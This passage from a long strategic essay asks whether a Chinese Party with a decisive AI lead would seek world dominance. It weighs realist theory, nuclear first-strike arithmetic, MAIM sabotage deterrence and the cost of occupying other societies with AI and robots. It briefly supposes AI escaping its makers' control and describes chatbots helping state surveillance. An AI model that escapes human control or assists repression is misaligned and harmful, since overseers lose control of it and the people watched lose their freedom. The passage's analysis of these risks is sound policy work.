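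These arguments are mostly about how expansion can backfire. Coalitions, arms races and failed bids are reasons for restraint only while other states can resist, and a decisive AI advantage is by definition large enough to overcome their resistance. Jervis himself argued that the danger depends partly on whether attack is easier than defence. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Trager 2024) summarises a large literature on this point, in which even states with little interest in their neighbours' territory may attack out of fear when attack has the advantage. Stephen Van Evera, another defensive realist, includes "defensive expansionism" among the causes of war that easy conquest helps to explain. Defensive realists therefore expect less expansion than Mearsheimer does in the present world, but many of them would expect a frightened state to expand if expansion became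 easy.

In the situation that Jervis and Trager describe, both sides can attack, and each fears that the other will strike first. A Party with a decisive lead would not have this fear, because no other state could launch a successful first strike against it. Conquest would be easy but less urgent, which is one reason to expect less aggression from a state with a monopoly. Weaker states would be the ones afraid, and they might be tempted to attack before the lead was complete.

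### How much safety a state wants

Waltz and Mearsheimer agree on nearly every assumption but disagree about expansion. This puzzled Glenn Snyder, who concluded that Mearsheimer relies on an unstated sixth assumption, that great powers value security very highly. Snyder calls Waltz's states "satisficers", which stop when they have enough safety, and Mearsheimer's states "maximizers", which always want more of it.

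Suppose a state has a 98 percent chance of surviving the next few decades, and dominance would raise it to 99 percent. A maximizer would give up anything it valued less than that extra percentage point. A satisficer content with 95 percent would decline dominance even if it required no sacrifice. The idea that states are satisficers is a view about motives, and it is the part of defensive realism that would still hold if expansion required little sacrifice. But restraint can also come from a weaker motive that looks the same from outside. Snyder points out that states may keep seeking safety until the next gain is worth less than what they would have to give up for it. Such a state seems satisfied under current conditions but seeks more safety when the required sacrifice shrinks.

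Snyder found it ironic that two theorists of the international system differ most about a fact internal to each state, so we can't use either theory to determine which kind of state China is. The Party's security doctrine suggests that it highly values staying in power. The modest terms it accepted from Norway suggest that it can tolerate some danger, or at least some irritation.

Slenzok (2025) argues in *What is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism?* that Mearsheimer's theory requires states to treat survival as an absolute goal, for which they would sacrifice anything, and that no state does so. Resources are scarce, so a government that buys another missile has less to spend on schools and pensions. Each addition to security is also worth less than the one before, so the leaders of a country as safe as Turkey, which is far from being a hegemon, might reasonably spend the next billion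 on something other than security.

This criticism is persuasive against a general law of politics, but weaker against an argument that expansion would require little sacrifice. In Slenzok's account, governments turn down extra security because they would have to give up something better. If AI systems designed the weapons, ran the factories and did most of the fighting, a state might achieve dominance without cutting much from schools or pensions. Even a government that does not treat survival as an absolute goal could accept more security if it had to give up very little for it.

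Two of Slenzok's other objections do not depend on how difficult or risky it is to gain dominance. He argues that a leader who wants to stay in power usually faces his most pressing threats at home, which fits both the record of how dictators fall and the Party's own account of the Soviet collapse. Dominance over other states would not reduce most of those threats. He also doubts that leaders plan for the distant future, as Mearsheimer's theory requires. Elected politicians think about the next election, while dictators, who usually cannot leave their office to their children, have little personal stake in what happens to the regime after them.

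The Party only partly fits this description. It has official goals for 2049, the centenary of the People's Republic, and has already outlived several leaders. But Xi Jinping is 73. A gamble that pays off over half a century is worth little to him if he cares mainly about his own time in office, though much more if he cares about the Party's place in history.

### Closed regimes with free neighbours

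Besides the foreign armies that Mearsheimer's states fear, a dictatorship may fear the existence of freer countries, which could give it a reason to seek dominance even if no army threatened it. Bryan Caplan described this mechanism in his chapter *The totalitarian threat* (Caplan, 2008), which he had previewed on Econlib (2005). He noticed that several totalitarian regimes softened or collapsed after a change of leader. Stalin's successors killed far fewer people, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume fairly normal lives after Mao, and the Soviet Communist Party eventually lost power.

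A regime could try to prevent this by keeping future leaders away from foreign ideas. Caplan argued that it cannot do so safely while free countries exist, because it would fall dangerously behind if it didn't learn from them. The people who do the learning include the next generation of leaders, and some of them come home doubting the system. With no free countries left, the regime would have nobody to keep up with and could close itself off completely. Caplan therefore considered movement towards world government the great political danger. On Econlib (2008), he gave a 5 percent chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand or more.

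Caplan's reasoning gives a closed regime a motive for global control unrelated to invasion. But AI might resolve the dilemma without global control. A Party whose own AI systems produced the world's best science would not need to send its future leaders to Stanford and could close China off without falling behind. The motive would therefore be weaker for a Party with a decisive lead than for one with a narrow lead, which would still need foreign knowledge.

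Stephen Clare, writing for the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, set out three conditions for totalitarianism that lasts indefinitely. A totalitarian regime has to emerge, and it has to dominate a large part of the world, either by force or by controlling a great power or a world government. It also has to entrench itself against the three things that have ended such regimes before: foreign competition, resistance at home and failed successions. Clare thinks advanced AI could help a dictator with all three, for example by finding dissidents early or enforcing a dead leader's wishes.

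The Party already governs a great power, so it meets one version of Clare's second condition without controlling any other country. In a scenario he calls "one country is lost", a government uses AI to entrench itself permanently at home. It would not need to invent the technology, because it could buy, copy or steal it. He suggests that entrenchment inside one powerful country may be the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the distant future. Foreign competition would remain a danger to such a regime. But Clare lists four regimes that lost power through military defeat, those of Hitler, Mussolini, imperial Japan and the Khmer Rouge, and all four had attacked other countries first. None of them had a decisive lead, so their defeats are better evidence of how risky expansion is today than of how risky it would be for a state with such a lead.

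Clare also roughly estimates a 25 percent chance that technology will make permanent entrenchment possible in the next century, a 25 percent chance that someone will then attempt it, and a 5 percent chance that the attempt will succeed. The product is about 0.3 percent. These probabilities do not match his three conditions, and he stresses that he is very unsure of them.

The argument from regime security challenges the second figure. If every regime with the means would make the attempt, that figure should be close to 100 percent, and the total would rise to about 1.25 percent. The total would still be small because the third figure is low. Clare set it low partly because he expects the rest of the world to resist, but a decisive AI advantage would already have overcome most of that resistance. His estimate helps in judging how likely the whole chain of events is, but it gives little guidance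 about what a regime would do once it had such an advantage.

### Rulers who imposed their own kind of government

There is some historical evidence that rulers intervene abroad to protect themselves at home. In *The Foreign Imposition of Domestic Institutions* (2002), John Owen identified 198 cases between 1555 and 2000 in which a state used force to create or preserve domestic institutions in another state. The intervening states had several types of regime, and they usually promoted their own type. Their targets tended to be unstable and strategically important.

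The cases cluster in three periods. Owen's later book, *The Clash of Ideas in World Politics*, extended the count to more than 200 cases since 1510, and Mark Haas's *Review Essay on John M. Owen* (2012) gives the periods as 1520 to 1650, 1770 to 1850, and 1917 onwards. These roughly match the struggles between Catholics and Protestants, between monarchists and republicans, and among communists, fascists and liberals. In such periods, rulers feared that a rival system abroad would inspire its sympathisers at home to revolt. The fear was often reasonable, as revolutions tend to spread. Owen wrote in *The Ideas-Power Nexus* that suppressing a rival ideology in a neighbouring country could, under certain conditions, make rulers more secure at home. He found that monarchies, communist states, fascist states and liberal democracies all behaved this way.

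A Party that fears colour revolutions and blames Western embassies for dissent closely fits Owen's pattern. His findings are the best historical support for the idea that a defensive regime may go beyond the veto that Mearsheimer's theory implies and try to control how other countries govern themselves. But the great powers Owen studied mostly imposed institutions on smaller states that mattered to them, and did not try to spread them worldwide. Because he lists only interventions, his work also cannot show how often frightened rulers left their neighbours alone.

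Haas's review gives two further reasons for caution. Imposing a regime on a rival makes the rival desperate, so its hostility grows before the imposing state becomes any safer. Rulers also fear foreign ideas less when their own position improves, either because their people accept their rule more readily or because they have better means of repression. AI could supply those means, and a Party that could identify and stop every organised protest would have less reason to care how Taiwan or the United States chose its leaders.

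Rulers can also make the world safer for their system without overthrowing anyone. In the Miller Center's *The Irony of China*, Owen argues that the US-built international order pressed China to become democratic or stay weak, and that the Party is now trying to redesign that order to favour authoritarian government. In Democracy Paradox's *Alexander Cooley and Alexander Dukalskis Fear Autocracies Are Hijacking the International Order* (2026), the two political scientists describe how authoritarian money and power already affect what universities, sports and media discuss in foreign countries that remain democracies.

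### How large a gamble survival could justify

How much risk a regime should take depends strongly on how much danger it already faces. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose it has a 2 percent chance each year of falling to foreign causes. Its chance of surviving 50 years is then 0.98^50, or about 36 percent. If dominance reduced the yearly risk to 0.5 percent, that chance would rise to about 78 percent.

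To achieve dominance, the regime must take a one-time risk of ruin, *q*, for example through nuclear retaliation. Its chance of lasting half a century is 78 percent if the attempt succeeds and 36 percent if it never tries. A regime that cared only about lasting that long should therefore make the attempt if (1 − *q*) × 78 percent is greater than 36 percent, which is true for any *q* below about 53 percent.

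Suppose that AI first makes the regime safer without expansion, through better censorship, stronger defences and less dependence on imports. If the yearly risk from foreign causes falls to 0.2 percent, and dominance would reduce it only to 0.1 percent, the largest risk worth taking to gain dominance is about 5 percent. The table also shows the effect of a shorter horizon, such as that of an ageing leader.

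| Illustrative case | Yearly risk without dominance | Yearly risk with dominance | Survival without dominance | Survival with dominance | Largest one-time risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI protection at home, 50 years | 2% | 0.5% | 36% | 78% | 53% |
| No AI protection at home, 10 years | 2% | 0.5% | 82% | 95% | 14% |
| AI protection at home, 50 years | 0.2% | 0.1% | 90% | 95% | 5% |

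AI therefore lowers both the need to expand and the risk of expanding, and the result depends on which falls further. If AI reduced the one-time risk from 60 percent to 3 percent, the regime in the last row would still gain by expanding. If AI reduced it only to 10 percent, the regime would do better not to expand, even though the risk had fallen to a sixth of its original level.

A yearly risk of 2 percent is also very pessimistic, because it implies a 64 percent chance that foreigners will bring down the regime within 50 years. A risk of about 10 percent over the same period is roughly 0.2 percent a year. A Party that estimated its foreign risk at that level would already be close to the last row, even without any protection from AI.

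Dominance may create new dangers, such as revolts abroad or generals who grow powerful by policing other countries. In the first row, these dangers would cancel the benefit if they added 1.5 percentage points to the yearly risk. In the last row, 0.1 points would be enough. Coups and uprisings that are equally likely with or without dominance do not affect the comparison, because they reduce both chances of survival in the same proportion.

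The case against seeking dominance depends on the Party's protection lasting. Suppose the Party expected American laboratories to catch up within ten years and break through its defences, returning the yearly risk to 2 percent for the following four decades. It would then have about a 44 percent chance of surviving all 50 years. If dominance could hold the yearly risk at 0.1 percent throughout, the largest one-time risk worth taking to achieve it would rise from 5 percent to about 54 percent. A Party that was safe today could therefore have a strong reason to expand if it believed its safety would end when its rivals caught up.

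## Whether AI would make it cheap to defeat or coerce rivals

The risk to the Party in seeking global control depends mainly on what AI could do to other countries' armed forces. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, distinguishes two kinds of lead. A state with a decisive advantage can count on getting its way, but only one with an "overwhelming" advantage can do so with almost no harm to itself. A country with only a decisive advantage could be certain of winning a war and still expect to lose several cities. The fourth premise, that AI would let the Party dominate other countries without harm to itself, therefore holds only if the Party's advantage would be overwhelming.

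### Routes to a decisive lead

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) is the best-known argument that AI could give one state such a lead. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI. They warn that AI could produce "superweapons" that upset the balance of power, and compare a state that alone has superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

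In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, adds candidates that are more speculative, including nanotechnology and methods nobody has thought of yet. But he expects an early superintelligence to develop the easier technologies first, the ones people would probably have developed anyway within 20 to 50 years. If he is right, the first route that works will be one that strategists can already describe. These are the six routes they discuss most often.

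| Route | What it must achieve | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Faster weapons research | New weapons arrive sooner than rivals can adapt | Testing, factories and training still take time |
| Cyberattack on command systems | Leaders cannot order retaliation, and nobody retaliates without orders | Isolated networks, backups and standing instructions |
| Tracking submarines and mobile missiles | The attacker finds all of them at the same moment | Huge search areas, movement and decoys |
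| Missile defence | Almost nothing that survives a first strike gets through | Decoys are cheap, and missiles are not the only means of delivery |
| Mass autonomous forces | Armies collapse quickly, with few losses to the attacker | A nuclear-armed victim can still retaliate |
| Industrial growth | One country outproduces all its rivals together | Growth takes years, and does not remove rivals' nuclear weapons |

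Faster research would help with all the others. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) offer a thought experiment in which AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast from 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century of ordinary progress, and the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines would not yet have gone on its first patrol. They say that nobody has a sound way of projecting how much AI will speed up military science.

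James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, doubts that such progress would let anyone dominate a nuclear power. His main example, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND Corporation collection, is North Korea, which has 7 percent of America's population, 2 percent of China's and a tiny economy. Before nuclear weapons, such a country would have been helpless against a determined great power unless another one protected it. Today no one can safely invade it, and American superiority in almost every kind of weapon has not persuaded the Kim family to stop building bombs. A country with swarms of autonomous drones and automated factories would face the same difficulty against a nuclear-armed rival. Nuclear retaliation is therefore the hardest obstacle for any of the six routes.

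### What a second strike does to the price of war

A country's second-strike capability depends less on how many warheads it has than on how many would survive a surprise attack. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told 80,000 Hours in a 2026 interview that an attacker could defeat this capability by destroying the weapons, disabling the networks leaders use to order a launch, or shooting down whatever the victim launched.

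The United States keeps its strategic nuclear weapons in underground silos, on bombers and on submarines. Unlike China and Russia, it has no nuclear missiles on trucks, because Americans would not accept nuclear weapons being driven past their homes. Its land-based missiles would therefore be easier for the Party to target, since silos don't move, although their crews could launch before Chinese warheads landed.

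The submarines would be much harder to destroy. Seawater blocks radar, the boats are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with one another, and they reach the open ocean directly from both American coasts. Soviet submarines had to pass through narrow waters, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, and from the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was often good at following them. Even then, Winter-Levy says, it could never have destroyed the whole Soviet arsenal in a single strike. According to an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Chinese analysts have suggested using large groups of underwater drones to follow American submarines through chokepoints. But China has fewer places to wait for them than the US Navy had for Soviet submarines.

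Sinking nearly all American submarines and intercepting nearly all of the remaining warheads would not be enough to protect China's cities. Winter-Levy estimates that one submarine could carry at most about 200 warheads. Suppose ten American submarines are at sea, and the Party has a 90 percent chance of sinking each. On average, one escapes. If it fires 200 warheads, ten get through defences that stop 95 percent of them, and two get through defences that stop 99 percent. If it carried half as many, five would get through the weaker defences, leaving several Chinese cities in ruins, and one would get through the stronger defences, leaving one city in ruins.

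If the Party has a 90 percent chance of sinking each of ten submarines, and the chances are independent, it sinks all ten only 35 percent of the time (0.9^10). At 99 percent for each submarine, it sinks all ten 90 percent of the time. But the chances would be linked, since one breakthrough in sensing might expose every submarine and one countermeasure might hide them all. Sinking all ten is therefore more likely than the calculation suggests, but so is several submarines escaping together.

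*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the smallest prize that would justify a nuclear first strike:

V = [I + (1 − π)D] / π

Here π is the chance that the strike succeeds, D is the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I is what the Party loses by attempting it even if it succeeds. In the invented figures used earlier, dominance is worth 8 units to the Party and I is 3. If retaliation would end the Party's rule, D is 100, and the strike makes sense only if π is above about 95 percent. To reach that level against ten submarines at sea, the Party would need about a 99.5 percent chance of success against each one, even if everything else went perfectly.

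Deep bunkers might protect the leaders, but if Beijing and Shanghai were destroyed, the Party would have to hold on to power with a shattered economy and an army whose soldiers had lost their families. Even a purely selfish leadership should therefore see a few surviving enemy warheads as a grave danger. A worldwide veto over weapons and AI would also require the Party to disarm or intimidate every other nuclear power, including Russia, India, France and Britain, which bases its entire nuclear force on submarines.

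### Whether a large enough lead could defeat deterrence

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that disarming a major nuclear power has always been physically possible but too expensive. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the attacker can add missiles for a tenth of what the defender must spend to stop them. Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by about a factor of ten by the mid-2030s. If only one side has that AI, its interceptor might cost $100,000 while its rival's missile still costs $1 million. The leader could then afford enough satellites and underwater drones to search the oceans, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit to stop whatever its first strike missed.

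He also thinks that accurate missiles with small warheads could reduce deaths in the target country from tens of millions to tens of thousands. That would weaken the moral revulsion that has helped to prevent nuclear war. Pimpale writes mostly about an American lead, but his reasoning doesn't depend on which country leads.

Pimpale's own evidence supports a smaller fall in costs. He uses the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly, which spend 28 to 48 percent of their money on research and development and another 21 to 22 percent on administration. If AI reduced both to zero, total spending would fall by roughly half at one company and 70 percent at the other. The $10 million interceptor would then cost at least $3 million, still three times as much as the missile. To reach a tenfold reduction, AI would also have to cut most of the cost of parts and production. Pimpale answers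 that suppliers' prices also include a lot of design and testing. For example, a device that satellites use to orient themselves can sell for over $100,000 although its parts may cost a few thousand. His answer is plausible for specialised components, but less so for fuel, metal and launches.

Industrial growth is another way around the problem. A country that produced ten times as much as its rivals could spend $3 million on every interceptor and still outbuild them.

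Fearon thinks that no budget could give a leader enough confidence to try to destroy all of a rival's weapons. Thousands of sensors, missiles and computer programs would have to work together on the first attempt, and nobody could rehearse against a real enemy. He cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that combining the data needed to find every weapon may be too hard for any computer, even a quantum one. The victim could also make the search harder by using decoys or by moving weapons at random, which no amount of intelligence could predict.

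Many countermeasures need no advanced AI. Lalwani mentions netting over roads and dummy launchers, and a submarine crew can broadcast recordings of other submarines. Attacks on command systems might not prevent retaliation either. British submarines, for example, carry sealed letters from the prime minister that may contain orders to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed. If missile defences became nearly perfect, a threatened country could deliver bombs by underwater drone or smuggle them in beforehand. Russia is already developing a nuclear-armed torpedo, Poseidon, partly because it fears American missile defences.

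But a country needs time to take these steps. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that the US Navy began building its first Columbia-class submarine in 2020 and plans to finish it in 2031, and that even modest changes to American warheads usually take a decade. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that nuclear weapons would protect a country without comparable AI only temporarily, because it could not improve its forces fast enough to keep its deterrent.

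Much of the disagreement is about how much superintelligence can do in principle. Fearon objects that if we may imagine any ability that physics allows, we can suppose any threat, however dire, and planning becomes pointless. Rendall and colleagues reply, in effect, that humans guessing whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how people might defeat them. Both points are fair. Fearon's objections are convincing for a lead of a few years in technologies we know, but we can learn little from them about what might result from a century of research compressed into a decade.

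The two camps disagree less than they appear to. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a summary of *Superintelligence Strategy*, concedes that defeating mutual assured destruction, in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked, is "a high bar". Fearon accepts that AI could make a first strike less hopeless than it is now. But a leadership that mainly wants to survive would need more than a better chance of success. Lalwani asks whether an American president would trust an AI system that reported the location of all of China's nuclear weapons with certainty. Xi Jinping would have the same reason to hesitate, and he would also be relying on the People's Liberation Army, which has not fought a major war since 1979.

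### The years before the lead is complete

A country that set out to launch thousands of interceptors could not hide them. Long before the system worked, rivals would have reason to build more weapons, put their forces on higher alert or attack the AI programme behind it. *Against racing to AGI* describes how the fear of a disarming strike could lead nuclear powers to treat ambiguous warnings as real attacks. The RAND collection's editors note that a state might strike first because it believed, rightly or wrongly, that its deterrent was about to fail.

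Experts disagree about whether pursuing dominance slowly would be safer than pursuing it quickly. Pruet and colleagues argue that the country behind has little to gain by attacking if AI's benefits arrive gradually, but a much stronger motive if they arrive abruptly. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, expect a gradual lead to fail because rivals would see it coming and either interfere in time or copy enough to keep up. A rival might see the danger for years but never consider a single month's progress serious enough to start a war. If so, the Party's best chance would be a lead that grew steadily without sudden jumps, though this would also give others the most time to steal Chinese methods.

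Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that anyone would attack a rival's AI programme. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, a cyberattack may not stop the programme, and it is hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over research that looks harmless. But they also note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and might do so again if a rival's AI systems were visibly improving themselves. Taiwan adds to the danger because it produces many of the most advanced chips and is already the most likely place for a war between China and the United States.

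### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues propose using this danger as a deterrent. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, any state that tried to gain sole control of superintelligence could expect rivals to sabotage the attempt, so no state would try. The name imitates mutual assured destruction, but states would threaten to disable AI projects before they succeed rather than to destroy cities afterwards. Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM already roughly describes relations between the AI powers, because data centres are easy to damage.

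Proponents usually imagine China sabotaging an American project, but the same logic applies in reverse. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* suggests that the United States might threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centres if China were about to win. Attacks could range from tampering with computer code to missile strikes, and a government would probably start with the mildest.

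Delaney breaks the idea into three claims and estimates the chance of each, given the earlier ones.

1. The country behind expects to lose nearly all its power if its rival gets superintelligence alone (70 percent).
2. It responds with sabotage that delays the rival by at least six months (60 percent).
3. The leader backs down rather than risk a world war (60 percent).

All three hold about 25 percent of the time. The figures also imply a 17 percent chance that the country behind carries out serious sabotage and the leader refuses to back down (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4). If the Party were ahead, it would face that risk of war before it had any of the safety dominance was meant to bring.

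Delaney chose these numbers for an American lead. Washington might be quicker than Beijing to treat a rival's superintelligence as a mortal threat, since American politicians already speak of an AI race for dominance. The Party might be less willing to back down because no voters could punish it for risking war, although a leadership focused on survival has its own reasons to be careful. If the first estimate rose to 85 percent and the third fell to 45, the total would be almost unchanged at about 23 percent, but the chance of sabotage followed by defiance would rise to 28 percent.

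Critics doubt that governments would know when to act against a rival's AI project. A nuclear launch is a single event, while AI projects advance in small steps, and the leading country could keep each step too small to provoke an attack. It could also move its computers underground or spread training over many sites. Delaney answers that unclear limits can still deter, as they do when Russian pilots approach NATO airspace, and that protecting data centres would take much time and money. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a defence of MAIM published in AI Frontiers, adds that superintelligence would create these tensions whether or not anyone adopted MAIM.

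The objection about small steps is a serious problem for the argument from regime security, because it suggests the Party might gain a large lead without provoking an attack. The other objections matter less while Chinese laboratories depend on scarce chips and overseas data centres, which rivals can cut off without a missile strike.

### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap*, by Katzke and Futerman, argues against an American crash programme to build superintelligence before China does. Supporters of such a programme assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about survival. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and try to show that they make a race a bad idea. They argue that rivals would have a strong reason to attack before anyone gained such an advantage,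 and that a leader could avoid this in only three cases. Its rivals might not understand the stakes, but then it would have no reason to race. It might keep the project secret, but that is unlikely when the project needs so much electricity and equipment. Or the race might be so close that every side still hoped to win, but that would leave no time for safety.

A decisive AI lead would carry two further dangers even without a war. First, an AI that could defeat any army would be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it, and the pace needed to get so far ahead would leave them little time to learn how to control it. Second, even an AI that obeyed would give immense power to whoever gave it orders. Katzke and Futerman worry about what that would do to American democracy. The Party might find this just as alarming, because insiders have removed far more dictators than foreigners have. A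 general or laboratory director in charge of such a system could threaten the leadership in a way that no American president can today.

They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their example, each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. If the chance that the rival holds back is *p*, holding back earns 10*p* points on average and racing earns 1 + *p*, so a country should hold back whenever *p* is greater than one in nine.

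The argument depends on winning alone being worth only 2 points. Katzke and Futerman make it low because the winner might face war, lose control of its AI or fall to a coup. If the Party thought it could avoid those dangers, and valued permanent safety from America at 12 points, racing would be better whatever America did. The trap is therefore a good argument against starting a bid for dominance, but a poor one against using an advantage the Party already has, because by then the race is over and the Party has survived it.

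### Three kinds of advantage

A large Chinese lead could take several forms, and each would give the Party different powers of compellence, meaning the use of threats rather than conquest to force another state to act. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish a "strategic monopoly", which no rival can resist, from "subnuclear dominance", which leaves nuclear weapons as rivals' last defence. A third form is a mostly industrial lead.

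| Kind of lead | What rivals still have | What the Party could compel | Likely limit on the scale of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defeats nuclear deterrence | No reliable way to retaliate | Disarmament and closure of AI laboratories worldwide | Step 3 or above |
| Large, but leaves deterrence intact | Nuclear weapons that would survive an attack | Concessions near China, and from states without reliable nuclear protection | Step 2 |
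| Mostly industrial | Working armed forces and nuclear weapons | Concessions worth less to the target than Chinese trade | Step 1, with influence beyond it |

**A lead that defeats nuclear deterrence** would let the Party veto weapons and AI worldwide, possibly without ever attacking. Pimpale notes that a state able to win almost any war would have enormous bargaining power even if it never used a nuclear weapon. In this case the military half of the fourth premise holds, although the Party would still have to supervise the countries it had disarmed.

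**A large lead that leaves nuclear deterrence intact** would help the Party most in Asia. Better targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of a war over Taiwan. Japan and South Korea, which have no nuclear weapons, would then have to consider whether the United States would risk its own cities to defend them after losing the conventional war. Some of China's neighbours might then send American troops home.

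The same lead would not be enough to make the United States give up its missiles. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. Strength matters less than how much each side cares about the outcome. Americans would be defending their independence, while the Party would be trying to make an already strong position safer, so Washington should be willing to accept more risk. By the same reasoning, the Party would have the advantage over Taiwan if Beijing cares more about it than Washington does, as it may.

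**A mostly industrial lead** would let the Party apply stronger economic pressure than it has already used on Australia and Lithuania. It could offer goods that nobody else could make, and withhold them from governments that annoyed it. But a nuclear power could refuse its demands and accept being poorer. Winter-Levy points out that the American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, yet Washington has little leverage over Moscow on matters that Russian leaders consider vital.

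An industrial lead could grow into either of the others if Chinese factories turned to making drones, satellites and interceptors. The Modern War Institute essay argues that advantages in finding hidden weapons may be brief and hard to measure, so the Party might not know when it had moved from one kind of lead to another. If it wrongly believed that it had overcome its rivals' deterrent, it would discover the mistake only after attacking. Its rivals would be unsure too, and a government that no longer trusted its submarines to stay hidden might give in to a threat that the Party could not safely carry out.

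## Whether AI would make it cheap to govern or supervise other societies

In 2003 American forces took Baghdad in about three weeks. They then spent more than eight years trying to control Iraq, and most of the nearly 4,500 American deaths there came after the Iraqi army had collapsed. A Party whose AI could disarm every rival might face the same problem on a far larger scale. The fourth premise therefore holds only if AI would make foreign societies easy to rule, or at least to supervise, as well as to defeat.

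### How many people an occupation takes

Occupying forces mostly guard roads and officials, search cars, question witnesses and protect anyone who cooperates with them, rather than fight. Quinlivan (1995), in *Force Requirements in Stability Operations*, argued that the size of the force needed therefore depends on a country's population, and much less on its number of rebels. He compared past operations by the ratio of soldiers and police to residents. The last column of the table applies each ratio to the roughly 6.9 billion people outside China.

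| Operation | Security personnel per 1,000 inhabitants | Same ratio for the world outside China |
|---|---|---|
| American zone of Germany, after the surrender | 2.2 | 15 million |
| Indian Punjab, against Sikh militants | 5.7 | 39 million |
| Dominican Republic, 1965 | 6.6 | 46 million |
| Malaya, 1952, and Northern Ireland | about 20 | 138 million |

The highest ratio became a rule of thumb for success. The Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency* (2016) recounts that Quinlivan later applied it to Iraq, where 25 million people would have required 500,000 foreign troops. The United States and its allies kept fewer than half that number there. The 138 million troops required at this ratio would be almost 70 times China's active forces of about 2 million, or nearly one in five Chinese workers. Japan alone would require about 2.5 million.

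The rule is rough. Quinlivan called his cases suggestive, and some of them were not successes. The Dupuy Institute analysed 83 conflicts and found that results closely followed the ratio of troops to insurgents, with the government side almost always winning when it had more than ten troops per insurgent. If that is the better measure, a state that could use AI to stop rebels from organising would need far fewer troops. But *Tailored Force Requirements for Counterinsurgency Strategies* finds that foreign forces relying on coercion, as the Party probably would, have needed more troops per inhabitant than those that tried to win people over.

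Occupiers can do less of the work themselves by hiring locals. In Malaya, about 71,000 of the 111,000 full-time security personnel were police and special constables, most of them recruited locally. But local recruits may have their own loyalties. The Afghan army, which the United States had spent almost twenty years building, collapsed within weeks in 2021.

### Which jobs AI could do

Analysts and censors would be the easiest to replace with AI. An occupier used to need thousands of people who could read the local language, but language models can now read nearly every language. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) lists abilities that chatbots share with state surveillance systems, such as sorting texts by topic, mapping who knows whom and picking names out of documents. It also describes users who had ChatGPT debug a tool for monitoring social media. According to its promotional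 material, the tool's findings could go to Chinese embassies. Much of an administrator's work is also paperwork that AI could do, such as assessing taxes and issuing permits.

Police and soldiers are harder to replace because their work requires people or machines to be physically present. If AI did 90 percent of the work of 138 million people, the Party would still need almost 14 million people, about seven times its active forces. To manage with its current 2 million, it would have to automate about 98.5 percent of the work.

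A country with a decisive AI advantage might be able to supervise other societies with robots. If a patrol robot costs $20,000, lasts five years and does the work of one person, 138 million of them would cost nearly $2.8 trillion, about a seventh of China's annual output. Replacing them would cost about $550 billion a year, roughly twice China's official military budget. Automated factories could lower these costs. If the Party could keep control of its own AI, the robots also wouldn't desert or refuse to fire on a crowd, which would appeal to leaders who remember that Soviet troops stopped obeying.

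Numbers alone therefore don't rule out a worldwide occupation. Robots would be less useful for persuading a frightened witness to talk, or for telling a smuggler from a rebel when neither carries a phone. An occupier that gets such judgements wrong makes new enemies, and robots can repeat the same mistake in many towns at once.

### What Chinese surveillance has achieved at home

Xinjiang, the region where most Uyghurs live, is the closest thing to a trial of high-technology occupation. After Chen Quanguo became its Party secretary in August 2016, the region advertised 100,680 security jobs in a year, thirteen times the earlier annual average. *China's Repression and Internment of Uyghurs* (Zenz 2018), congressional testimony drawn from a study with James Leibold, estimated that Xinjiang had 478 police per 100,000 people by 2017, compared with 212 nationally. East Germany had about 453 police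 per 100,000 people in 1989.

The build-up of technology thus came with a huge increase in staff. By 2016 the regional capital, Urumqi, had more than 160,000 security cameras and 1,000 people watching them around the clock. It also had an estimated 86,000 police, assistants and volunteers patrolling the small zones into which officials had divided the city. That is roughly 25 for every 1,000 residents, a higher ratio than the British had in Malaya. Zenz found that surveillance across the region still depended heavily on people to patrol, check identity cards and search phones. The authorities also sent hundreds of thousands of people, perhaps more than a million, to internment camps, so nobody can credit the cameras alone with keeping the region quiet.

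Xinjiang had 4.8 police per 1,000 people, or about 7.8 including an estimated 70,000 paramilitary police whom Zenz left out. Policing the world outside China at that ratio would require 54 million people. But these figures predate modern AI, which could replace the 1,000 staff watching Urumqi's cameras.

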